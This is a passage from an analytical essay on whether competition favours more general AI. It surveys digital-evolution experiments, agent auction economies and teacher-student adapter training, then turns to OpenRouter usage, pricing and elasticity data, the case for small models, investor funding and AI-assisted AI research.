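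*The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, 2022) lists nine logic operations that Avida programs can perform. The simplest is NOT, which flips every bit of a number, and the hardest is EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues tested how EQU could evolve. They rewarded every operation in 50 populations, with larger rewards for harder operations, and 23 of those populations evolved EQU. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it.

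No single simpler operation was essential, and populations reached EQU by different routes. But when simpler operations earned no reward, programs partway to EQU gained nothing from their progress and were slower than their rivals. A large reward for a complex ability was therefore not enough to make it evolve. AI companies differ from these programs in that investors can fund them while their work earns nothing.

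Complexity grew in Avida because the experimenters rewarded it. The result therefore supports the ratchet claim only where something in the environment rewards each added ability enough to outweigh its disadvantages.

### One rival or many

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs fight each other directly. A simulator loads programs called warriors at random positions in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its rival's code. A warrior loses when all its processes have hit instructions that terminate them. Some warriors scatter these instructions across the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the rival's code before attacking.

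In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify programs called warriors. A warrior scored points for every moment it survived, and more per moment once its rivals were dead. If one of two warriors died halfway through a fight, the survivor got 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. Warriors lost no points for their length or for the computing power they used.

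The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, using 1,000 rounds of modification. Together these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt, without any evolution, beat only 1.7% on average. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied just 27.9% on average, because it had only needed to work against its one training opponent. Matching the collective result in a real contest would require knowing the opponent in advance and choosing the right specialist.

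In a second experiment, the opponents kept changing. The researchers started from each of 96 human-written warriors, evolved a warrior to beat it, then evolved another to beat the recent winners, and so on. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it could beat or tie without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written ones.

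Generality rose even when each new warrior trained only against the latest winner. This is possibly because each search began with all the earlier winners, whose code could preserve what had worked.

Warriors fell into fewer cycles when they faced a longer list of past rivals. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can happen when a lineage faces only the latest winner. When Kumar and colleagues lengthened the list from one past winner to ten, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

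This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a ratchet, and it depends on old rivals staying in the contest. Markets mostly lack this feature, because a product only has to beat what is on sale now. AI developers do something similar, though, when they check that a new model still passes old tests.

Warriors from different starting points also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was so weak that Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by pooling many runs, and on the curve they fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Part of that slowdown is automatic, because each new rival makes up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents, falling from a tenth for the tenth rival to what would be a hundredth for the hundredth.

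The experiment measured breadth only within Core War, since even a warrior that beats 80% of its opponents can't do anything else. That breadth may also have needed little sophistication. The warriors that scored best tended to run many processes at once, which works more through redundancy than judgement, because a rival has to stop every process.

The competition was also not fully open. The search grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and a new warrior could replace only the current best in its group. When the researchers removed the groups and made all candidates compete for one place, the warriors got worse, especially in later rounds, so some protection from competition helped produce better warriors.

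### Agents that buy the right to act

A warrior has to fight the whole battle by itself, whereas agents in *Economy of Minds* can pass a job from one to the next, which makes breadth less necessary. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a fixed bid, a stock of money and two language-model prompts, one for when to volunteer and one for what to do.

At each step of a task, the agents that volunteer enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward that the task pays out:

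*winner's new wealth = old wealth − its bid + reward*

*previous agent's new wealth = old wealth + winner's bid*

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner acts first, so its payment of 2 leaves the economy. The solver then pays the planner 5, the checker pays the solver 8, and the checker receives the 10. They gain 3, 3 and 2 respectively. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the other two still gain 3 each. Checkers that keep paying for bad work go bankrupt, and then bad work no longer sells for that price.

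Agents also pay rent periodically, and the system removes any whose wealth falls below zero. It replaces them with modified copies of rich agents and corrected versions of bankrupt ones. The system sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the newcomer one trial.

Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of acting at that point, if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep appearing. If acting is worth 8 and the highest bid is 5, a newcomer can bid a little over 5 and still make a profit, and later newcomers can bid higher until the profit is gone. An agent can therefore earn much only at steps it performs better than other agents do, no matter how many other steps it can perform.

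The headline result comes from MATH, a set of competition math problems. Agents based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, each limited to short outputs, improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. A complete agent, which is the same model solving each problem alone without those limits, scored 51.9%. The limited agents averaged 43.9% across runs, which is lower than the complete agent's score.

The economy did better in financial research, where its mean was 52.5% against 45.0% for the complete agent, but with only 20 test questions, that lead amounts to one or two questions. Most of the gain came from adding and removing agents, and less from the auction. The mean fell to 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without modified copies of successful agents, and 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones.

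### Why the generalist did not take over

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would dominate. In the financial tasks, an ordinary agent could use only one of four tools, such as company filing search or web search. The researchers added an agent that could use all four. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single agent for the rest of training. The numbers of filing specialists and web search specialists each grew to roughly five to eight.

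Their prompts suggest a reason. The filings specialist's prompt came to focus on a few serious mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year or confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. The generalist's prompt accumulated general advice to break the question into parts, cover every year, compare sources and check that the answer was a plausible size. This made the generalist more careful, but no better than a specialist at any particular step.

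The auction rule may have exaggerated the specialists' lead. Bids never change, and each newcomer bids more than the agents it first competes with. A lineage that is already multiplying therefore keeps producing agents that outbid an older generalist, at least until they go bankrupt. The result also comes from a single case study with 30 training tasks.

Coordination was also almost free. Every agent used the language model at every step to decide whether to volunteer, but paid nothing for this apart from the rent. If agents were charged for each decision, a team of 15 specialists would pay much more than one generalist working alone.

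A more basic limit is that all the agents, including the generalist, shared one frozen model. As in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, selection could change only the prompts, so no lineage could gain or lose underlying capability. The experiment is still evidence that narrow instructions can beat broad ones.

In scientific research, the same rules made one lineage of agents broader. The agents began with separate roles, such as planning, carrying out a calculation and verifying it. An early success, on a problem about superconducting circuits, took ten steps, with verifiers repeatedly checking the executors' work. Over the following tasks, the prompts of one executor lineage came to include much of this checking, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations.

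By the 33rd task, the system needed only a plan, one turn by an executor and a final answer, although verifiers were still available. Descendants of that executor handled nine of the eleven successful tasks, in subjects ranging from cosmology to pharmacology.

The financial generalist had acquired similar checking habits but did not spread. The most likely explanation is that the financial tasks had less in common than the science problems. A routine for testing a derivation helps in both physics and chemistry, whereas searches of company filings and searches of the web fail in different ways. This fits the earlier point that breadth takes less of the training budget when the same training helps with many tasks.

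### Competition as a cause of specialisation

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) makes the stronger claim that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. Eight identical learners face a changing environment, such as a market that may be rising, falling, flat or volatile. In each round they see which condition holds, and each chooses one of five prediction methods. Only the learner with the best result learns from the round. Li applied this setup to data on cryptocurrencies, commodities, weather, sunlight, traffic and air quality, with 500 rounds per trial. No learner dies or reproduces, so this is learning under competition rather than selection between lineages.

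Each learner has an affinity for each condition, which grows when it wins there. Li measures how concentrated these affinities are:

*specialisation index = 1 − H / ln R*

Here *R* is the number of conditions and *H* is the entropy of the affinities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The index is 0 for a learner with equal affinities and 1 for a learner with all its affinity in one condition. With four conditions, a learner with 70% of its affinity in one and 10% in each of the others scores 0.32. A learner with 92.5% in one and 2.5% in each of the others scores 0.75.

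The average index was 0.75 when learners received a bonus for working in their preferred condition. Without the bonus it was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. Competition alone had some effect, but more than half of the 0.75 came from the bonus, which directly rewards specialisation.

Li also offers a proof that identical learners can't form a stable arrangement when there are more learners than conditions. The proof assumes that the winner takes everything, that conditions are about equally valuable, and that learners with the same speciality are equally likely to win. If a condition is worth *V* and *k* learners specialise in it, each earns *V/k* on average, less any cost of competing. A learner in a crowded condition can therefore gain by moving to a less crowded one.

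The proof seems to miscount the learners in a condition after another joins. It divides the condition's value by one fewer than the number already there, when it should divide by one more. Suppose eight learners are spread over four conditions, two in each. Each earns *V/2*. A learner that moves joins two others and earns only *V/3*, so no learner gains by moving, even though each has an exact copy. The corrected argument still implies that eight learners won't all stay in one condition while the other three are empty. This is a much weaker result, and it allows several copies of the same specialist to coexist.

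The comparison with generalists is also incomplete. Li reports that the diverse population performed 26.5% better than one in which every learner always used the single best method. That is a weak baseline, as Li's illustrative figures for cryptocurrency show. One momentum method scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.50 in the four market conditions, an average of 0.625. A method that bets on prices returning to normal scores 0.90 in flat markets and 0.70 in volatile ones, the two conditions where momentum does worst. A generalist that switched between the two methods would average 0.825, the same as a team of specialists using those methods. Li acknowledges that the study lacks this kind of comparison.

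The experiment does not penalize such a generalist, because each learner keeps separate beliefs about every condition. The learners diverge mainly because losers learn nothing, so an early lucky win leads to more wins of the same kind. Companies, by contrast, can usually learn from a rival's success, and often copy it.

### Teachers and students

In *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), competition changed the models' weights as well as their behaviour. The researchers took a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, kept its weights fixed, and attached several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be trained. Some adapters were teachers, which invented programming puzzles, and the others students, which tried to solve them. A program checked the answers.

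A teacher's reward was the share of attempts that its student got wrong, unless the student got every attempt wrong, in which case the teacher earned nothing. If the student solved two out of eight, the teacher earned 0.75. Very easy puzzles and impossible ones earned little or nothing, so teachers did best with puzzles their students could barely solve. Every ten training steps, modified or combined copies of the strongest adapters replaced the weakest quarter of each group.

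For comparison, the researchers trained a single adapter that set puzzles for itself. It learned to set easy ones and solve nearly all of them. By the hundredth step, its puzzles included a program that only multiplies a number by three. With separate teachers and students, the puzzles became more complex throughout training, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other. The table gives average scores on three programming tests and seven mathematics tests.

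| Training | Programming | Mathematics | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.9% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| One adapter in both roles | 54.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| One teacher, one student (student's score) | 57.1% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Four teachers, four students (students' mean) | 58.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Eight teachers, eight students (students' mean, half the training) | 56.8% | 36.4% | 42.5% |

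The adapters trained only on programming but also became better at mathematics, and members of the same group differed little from one another. The improvement in mathematics is better evidence of growing breadth than the Core War results, because it was in a subject absent from training. However, the lead over the single adapter is uncertain, because it is about three points and the single adapter's average has a standard deviation of 3.2.

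One teacher and one student did almost as well as four of each. With only one adapter in each role, there was no weakest quarter to replace, so selection between lineages did not contribute to that pair's improvement. In the Price equation, all of that improvement belongs to the transmission term. Having a separate opponent that set the problems mattered most. A larger population helped on one test of recent competition programming, where four students averaged 27.4% and the lone student scored 17.3%, but the lone student was ahead on several other tests.

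### Which rules favoured breadth

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest causes. The table shows what each contest rewarded and whether larger size or more computation put a program at a disadvantage.

| Experiment | What brought success | Burden of size or computation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegelman's RNA, Tierra | Fast copying | Longer copying time | Shrinkage, and parasites in Tierra |
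| Avida | Fast copying and calculations | Longer copying time | Complex functions, when simpler ones also paid |
| Kumar and colleagues, fixed rival | Beating one opponent | No charge | Narrow warriors |
| Kumar and colleagues, changing rivals | Beating past winners | No charge | Broader warriors in one game |
| Qi and colleagues | Profit at single steps | Flat rent | Specialists in finance, a broader lineage in science |
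| Li | Winning a round | No charge | Partial specialisation |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Hard but solvable puzzles, and solving them | No charge | Broader models |

Varied challenges favoured general skill when each contestant had to face all of them alone. A Core War lineage could not use a different warrior against each opponent. The financial economy also had varied tasks, but its auction could give each step to a different agent, so no agent needed to be good at everything. This matches Levins's analysis of specialists that can stay in the setting that suits them. Core War warriors with only one fixed opponent to beat became specialists even without an auction.

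Programs shrank where extra length slowed copying and brought no reward. Extra length also slowed copying in Avida, but the rewards there could outweigh the slowdown, so slower copying alone doesn't determine whether programs shrink.

The modern results in favour of breadth come from contests with little or no penalty for longer reasoning. *PopuLoRA* reports that the population's answers grew to about 1,000 tokens while the single adapter's shrank to about 250, and neither was penalised for length. When Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged for every token, accuracy collapsed. A direct test would repeat the teacher and student contest with a charge for each token, and raise the charge until the gains in mathematics disappeared.

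## What buyers of AI pay for

In the AI market, customers determine which models succeed by choosing which ones to pay for, whereas researchers set the criteria for success in the experiments with competing programs. The typical model in use has improved quickly but is still well behind the best available, which suggests that customers don't always want the most capable model.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies two marketplaces where businesses rent models and pay by the token. OpenRouter passes requests from app developers to hundreds of models from different companies and charges a fee of about 5%. The paper uses daily prices and usage figures from OpenRouter's website, which are complete from January 2025. The second marketplace, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, runs the models itself. Its records show how much each firm used each model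 from July 2023 to June 2025, but the only widely used models it offered were OpenAI's.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and programmers, while Azure's probably include more established firms. Neither source covers people chatting with ChatGPT or similar products. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens.

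Demirer and colleagues measured capability with the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight tests of science, programming, mathematics, following instructions and other skills. Because the index reflects breadth as well as peak performance, it is a reasonable proxy for general capability. However, customers may value a rise from 20 to 21 on its 100-point scale differently from a rise from 60 to 61.

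### Leaders that last a few months

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens. In September the same ten had handled about 30%, and in February none of them existed. The leading companies changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose above 40% by midyear, and in late August xAI took customers from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap programming model.

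Turnover was just as quick in late 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, more than any other model, as Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Two weeks later a newer version had overtaken it, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). By late November the older version had fallen to 15.4 trillion tokens a week, while the newer one had risen to 65 trillion.

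Much of this turnover is between successive models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. The same thing happened when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 at nearly the same price. The ratchet claim is most convincing when prices are equal, as they almost were here, yet a substantial number of customers stayed with Claude 3.7.

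Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also released in February 2025, was fast and cheap but less capable than the leading models. It soon became one of the most used models on OpenRouter. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found no matching fall in the use of Flash's likely competitors and concluded that Flash had expanded the market. A weaker model can therefore spread without displacing a stronger one, by being cheap enough to use for tasks that nobody would have paid to automate with a stronger model.

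Capability seems to help a model keep its customers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Of the customers who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still using that model five months later. Customers who started later left sooner, and no group of Gemini 2.0 Flash customers stayed to the same degree. *State of AI* suggests that customers build their systems around the first model that can do a particular job. If so, being at the frontier brings a lasting advantage, but customers may also stay with an ageing model after better ones are released.

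### A thousandfold fall in price

The lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of roughly 1,000 in about two years, according to the 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, Journal of Economic Perspectives). Passages from the paper, reproduced in asator's German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attribute the fall to smaller models that do the work of larger ones, more efficient hardware and software, and competition. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026. It finds that prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At those rates, a mid-range model that cost five times as much as a cheap one would cost almost nine times as much three years later.

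On average, customers used these savings to move to better models rather than to pay less per token. Throughout 2025, the average price on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million tokens that customers sent, and between about $2 and $4 per million tokens that the models wrote. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 30 on the Intelligence Index. By the end of the year, it came from one that scored 44.

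This fits the simple fitness model described earlier, in which halving the cost of capability roughly doubles the best level of capability but barely changes total spending. The match is loose because the average price leaves out discounts for text a model has already processed and depends on which customers joined the market.

Even with these improvements, few customers were using the best models. In December 2025, nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less on the index, while the best model scored over 70. Price is probably the main reason. Each extra point typically comes with a price about 3.9% higher, so a model that scores ten points higher costs almost 50% more, and one that scores thirty points higher costs more than three times as much. Many tasks, like the earlier example worth less than $3, aren't valuable enough to justify the difference.

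Price doesn't explain everything, because open models should then have done much better. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so many companies can offer the same one and compete on price. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same score. Yet their share of tokens rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share "consistently below 30%", which overlooks the August peak.)

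The index may miss differences in quality, or customers may care about privacy, support and a familiar brand. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers often buy a whole service, of which the model is only one part. Established companies benefit from bundled products, trusted contracts and the effort it takes to switch. They also have enough computers to meet demand. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did not in July 2026, when demand for its new Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world, forced it to pause new subscriptions.

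### Programmers and translators

Market-wide averages hide large differences between uses. In the 30 days to December 6, 2025, the average score of models used on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens, was 51 for programming, 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. People also used much weaker models for role-play, in which they write stories or talk with invented characters. The programming average was about 20 points below the best score, although Demirer and colleagues describe programming as using models close to the frontier.

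Prices varied even more than scores. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent for search engine optimisation, which helps web pages rank higher in search results, and $0.17 for translation. Legal work averaged only $0.16, although legal mistakes can be expensive, so the stakes of a task don't reliably predict how much people will pay.

Most uses had a clear favourite. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Translation scored almost 8,000, about the same as a market where one company has 89% and another has the rest. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The market as a whole was less concentrated than most individual uses, because different models led in different uses.

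The mix of uses also changed. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. This shift would raise the average capability of models in use even if no customer switched models. Suppose programmers use models that score 51 and everyone else uses models that score 37. When programming grows from 11% of tokens to 50%, the average score rises from about 38.5 to 44. Some of the improvement in 2025 probably came from this shift, and that part would reverse if a less demanding use grew faster than programming.

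Most firms did not choose a different model for each task, though they could have. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with one model, which suggests that they were trying out the others. Using a single general model saves a firm from testing and maintaining several, which may be a large part of why buyers value breadth.

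OpenRouter's customers were less loyal. Borri and colleagues report that the average account used more than five models, and 70% used models from at least two providers. But these figures cover more than two years, in which many customers would have upgraded to newer models several times anyway, and OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy.

### How buyers respond to price

Two studies of OpenRouter reached different but compatible estimates of how use varies with price, because they made different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11, which means that a 10% price cut increases use by about 12%.

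Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash at about $0.15, yet it was used roughly one and a half times as much. Claude's customers cared about price, but they paid more for a more capable model. When better models cost more, the effects of price and quality on use partly cancel out, so a comparison across models makes price look unimportant.

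Demirer and colleagues compared companies offering the *same* open model. Because the weights are identical, a difference in use is more likely to reflect price. In simplified form, their equation is

*log(tokens) = −1.11 × log(price) + effects of speed, delay, provider, model and date*

Their estimate of the elasticity depends heavily on what they compare. It was 0.55 when they allowed only for the date and for features such as speed, 1.08 when they compared prices within the same model, and 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between providers.

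Neither figure measures the effect of every price falling at once. A company that cuts its price alone takes some customers from others offering the same model, but none gains this way if they all cut prices together. The response of the whole market should therefore be smaller than 1.11. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox, in which cheaper AI raises total spending on it, is unlikely in the short run. Over several years the response could be much larger, because firms need time to find new uses.

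An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for products that are technically identical. If customers always chose the cheapest supplier, a supplier could win nearly all of them with a small price cut. Part of even this measured response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can choose the provider for customers and takes price into account. Selection for low prices is therefore fairly weak from day to day, and an expensive supplier can survive for a long time.

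A low price is also not enough to make a model popular. Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used about one six-thousandth as much. Customers seem to want a minimum level of capability and to compare prices among the models that reach it.

### Cheap models in late 2026

Cheap models have become much more popular since Demirer and colleagues collected their data. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that models costing less than $1 per million input tokens received 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 and 41% by June. It also reports that AI agents overtook people as the main source of traffic around the start of February. An agent's request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a person's, which gives its owner more reason to seek a low price.

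In the week ending November 22, 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, up from about 7 trillion in the same week a year earlier. DeepSeek's newest Flash model accounted for 65 trillion of them, or 31%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The four most used models were all Chinese, and all were "Flash" versions, a label developers give to their faster, cheaper models.

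Spending went to different models. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a Chinese-language article on the same week (Liu, 2026), reports that software accounted for about 40% of all spending on OpenRouter. The largest part of the software work that the article describes was writing code, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending. DeepSeek's newest Flash model, the most used on the platform, came sixth with 5.2%.

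Use of expensive models can grow very fast even as their market share falls. Taboga reports that the closed models of the top American companies fell from 64% to 23% of tokens while their use increased almost fortyfold, so total use must have grown about 110-fold. In terms of the Price equation, these lineages had a high growth factor, but it was below the average.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of use. OpenRouter itself warns that its rankings measure neither users nor spending, and that some models write more than others. The same problem affects prices, because a model that charges little per token may need more tokens to do a job. Taboga compares the price per token of several models from mid-2026 with what it cost to run each of them through the whole Intelligence Index:

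| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of completing all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |

Kimi K3's price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost 71% as much to test because it generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model. GLM-5.2 was cheaper per token than Grok 4.5 but cost more over the whole set of tests. If cheaper models often use more tokens to do the same work, their share of tokens is larger than their share of the work.

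Cost per task can differ greatly even between one company's models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index and Muse Ember at 36, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. (The tests have changed since 2025, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.) The extra eight points are worth paying for only if a customer has tasks that Wonder can do and Ember can't.

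### The case for small models

Peter Belcak and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker Nvidia, went further in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent, they argue, mostly performs a few kinds of routine step, such as interpreting a command or filling in a form, and needs very little of what a large model can do. They recommend recording an agent's requests, grouping similar ones, and training a small model for each group.

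"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper also examines three agent systems and estimates that small models could handle about 60% of the requests in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. The researchers did not test these estimates by replacing the large models and measuring the results.

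Even if the estimates are right, the requests that still go to a large model limit the savings. Suppose all of an agent's requests cost the same, and small models take 60% of them at a twentieth of the price. The bill falls to 43% of its old level, and it would still be 40% if the small models were free. Once small models handle the routine steps, most of the money goes to the large model that does the rest.

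In a more recent test, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) trained small models for four jobs done alongside a frontier model: screening text for harmful content, choosing an agent's next action, answering financial questions, and drafting. In drafting, the small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time.

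The 4-billion-parameter screening model came within one point of the strongest open screening model on a standard accuracy measure and wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. The financial model beat seven open models on nine of ten tests. In simulations, drafting made large models up to 6.6 times as fast for a single user.

The results are good evidence that a small model can do one job well, but weaker evidence that it can replace a frontier model, because the agent tests compared it with open models of similar size. A small model used for drafting also needs a large model to check its guesses.

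Both groups also have commercial interests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for such small models. Nobody has built the chip yet, so its speed and energy figures are estimates. Nvidia's interest is less clear, because it publishes small models but also sells the chips that large ones need.

Usage data only partly support the argument. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter to medium and large ones during 2025. But small models are the easiest for a company to run on its own computers, where OpenRouter can't count their use, so their total use may have grown. OpenRouter also has an interest in this subject because it employs several of the researchers and earns fees from customers who want access to many models.

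### Weaker general models and narrow ones

A small or cheap model can still be general. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Muse Ember are, though they perform less well than more expensive models in the same families. A model that only screens text for harmful content is narrow, and Intercom's Apex is narrow in practice. Nearly all the demand for cheap models visible on OpenRouter goes to weaker general models. DeepSeek's Flash models can write code, write a poem or explain a contract, and in 2025 Google's models led in just over half of the categories of use.

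This changes what the growth of cheap models implies for the ratchet claim. Buyers have accepted somewhat lower peak performance for a lower price, but they have not had to give up much breadth, probably because much of the same training serves every task. A company hosting a general model can also use the same computers to serve translators one moment and programmers the next, whereas computers running a narrow model may sit idle.

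Narrow models are absent from these figures partly because OpenRouter's customers want to rent models that already exist, and few narrow models suit many different customers. Intercom's use of Apex, for example, wouldn't appear there. A company that trains a small model on its private data has the same reasons to keep it in-house. Narrow models could therefore do a large share of the world's AI work without having a noticeable share of this market.

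### Market shares as evidence of selection

When customers switch from one model to another, the mix of models in use changes, so the market is a selection process in at least a minimal sense. But a model's share can also change because its developer replaces it or because one kind of customer becomes more common. The rise in the median score from 30 to 44 combines all three effects.

The Claude Sonnet upgrades fall mostly under the Price equation's transmission term, because customers stayed with Anthropic while its product improved. xAI's gains in August 2025 came closer to selection between companies, but customers were choosing a fast, cheap model over the most capable ones, and xAI gave that model away for a time. The turnover among leading models therefore strongly suggests intense rivalry, but it gives little support to the claim that selection between companies favours general capability.

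Whether buyers appear to favour more capable models depends on whether we count tokens or revenue. The number of tokens a model handles roughly indicates how many copies of it are running, and by that measure buyers in late 2026 favoured cheap models with middling capability. Revenue better indicates whether a model's developer can afford a successor. Claude Opus 5.5 earned more than four times as much from writing code as DeepSeek's newest Flash model, although DeepSeek's model was by far the most used on the platform. A lineage can therefore make up a small share of the copies running and still bring in the most money for its next generation.

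## Why developers keep building more general models

The best general models keep improving even though many customers choose cheaper, weaker ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that, on an index that puts models of different ages on one scale, Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 by early June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on December 3. Several well-funded companies were trying to outdo one another throughout this period.

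This is the strongest evidence for the ratchet claim, because these models are general and their developers do compete. But rapid progress during competition doesn't prove that competition caused it. Developers have several reasons to build broader models, and most of them would also apply to a company without rivals.

### One training run, many markets

A training run costs the same whether the finished model serves one industry or ten. Suppose a run costs $5 billion, and the model could earn $1 billion from each of ten industries after operating costs. The developer would lose money by serving only one industry, but serving all ten would bring in twice the cost of training. Economists call this an economy of scope.

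The calculation works only if the same training helps in every industry. Otherwise, ten industries would need ten separate rounds of training, and costs would rise as fast as revenue. Such transfer between industries is common because reviewing a contract and planning a delivery route both take language, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. In the teacher and student contest described earlier, models trained only on programming also became better at mathematics.

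A general model also protects its developer against wrong guesses about demand. A company that had trained its models only to translate, for example, would have missed the rapid growth in the use of models for programming during 2025.

Developers also had an unusually dependable way to make models better at many things at once. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that language models make steadily fewer errors in predicting text as their size, training data and computing power increase. Text covers almost every subject, so a model that predicts it better tends to improve in many of them. A monopolist could have used this discovery just as well as a company facing competition.

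### Investors who pay in advance

A company with the best model can charge the most for difficult work such as programming. It can also raise money based on what its next model might do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts further investment.

Anthropic's stock offering in November 2026 shows how much money investors will put into an AI developer. The company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had committed to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The offering, the largest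 on record, would therefore cover little more than one year of those commitments.

Few investors would accept these terms if Anthropic planned to sell only today's models indefinitely. They are betting on large future profits, which gives Anthropic a reason to aim for abilities that no customer has asked for yet.

### Models that help build their successors

AI companies also use their models to do AI research, so a better model can speed up work on the next one. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

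*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability by giving 20 models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours, and the model interpreted the results. This separated judgement about experiments from programming skill. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt set the standard.

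The main measure is the compute multiplier:

*compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs*

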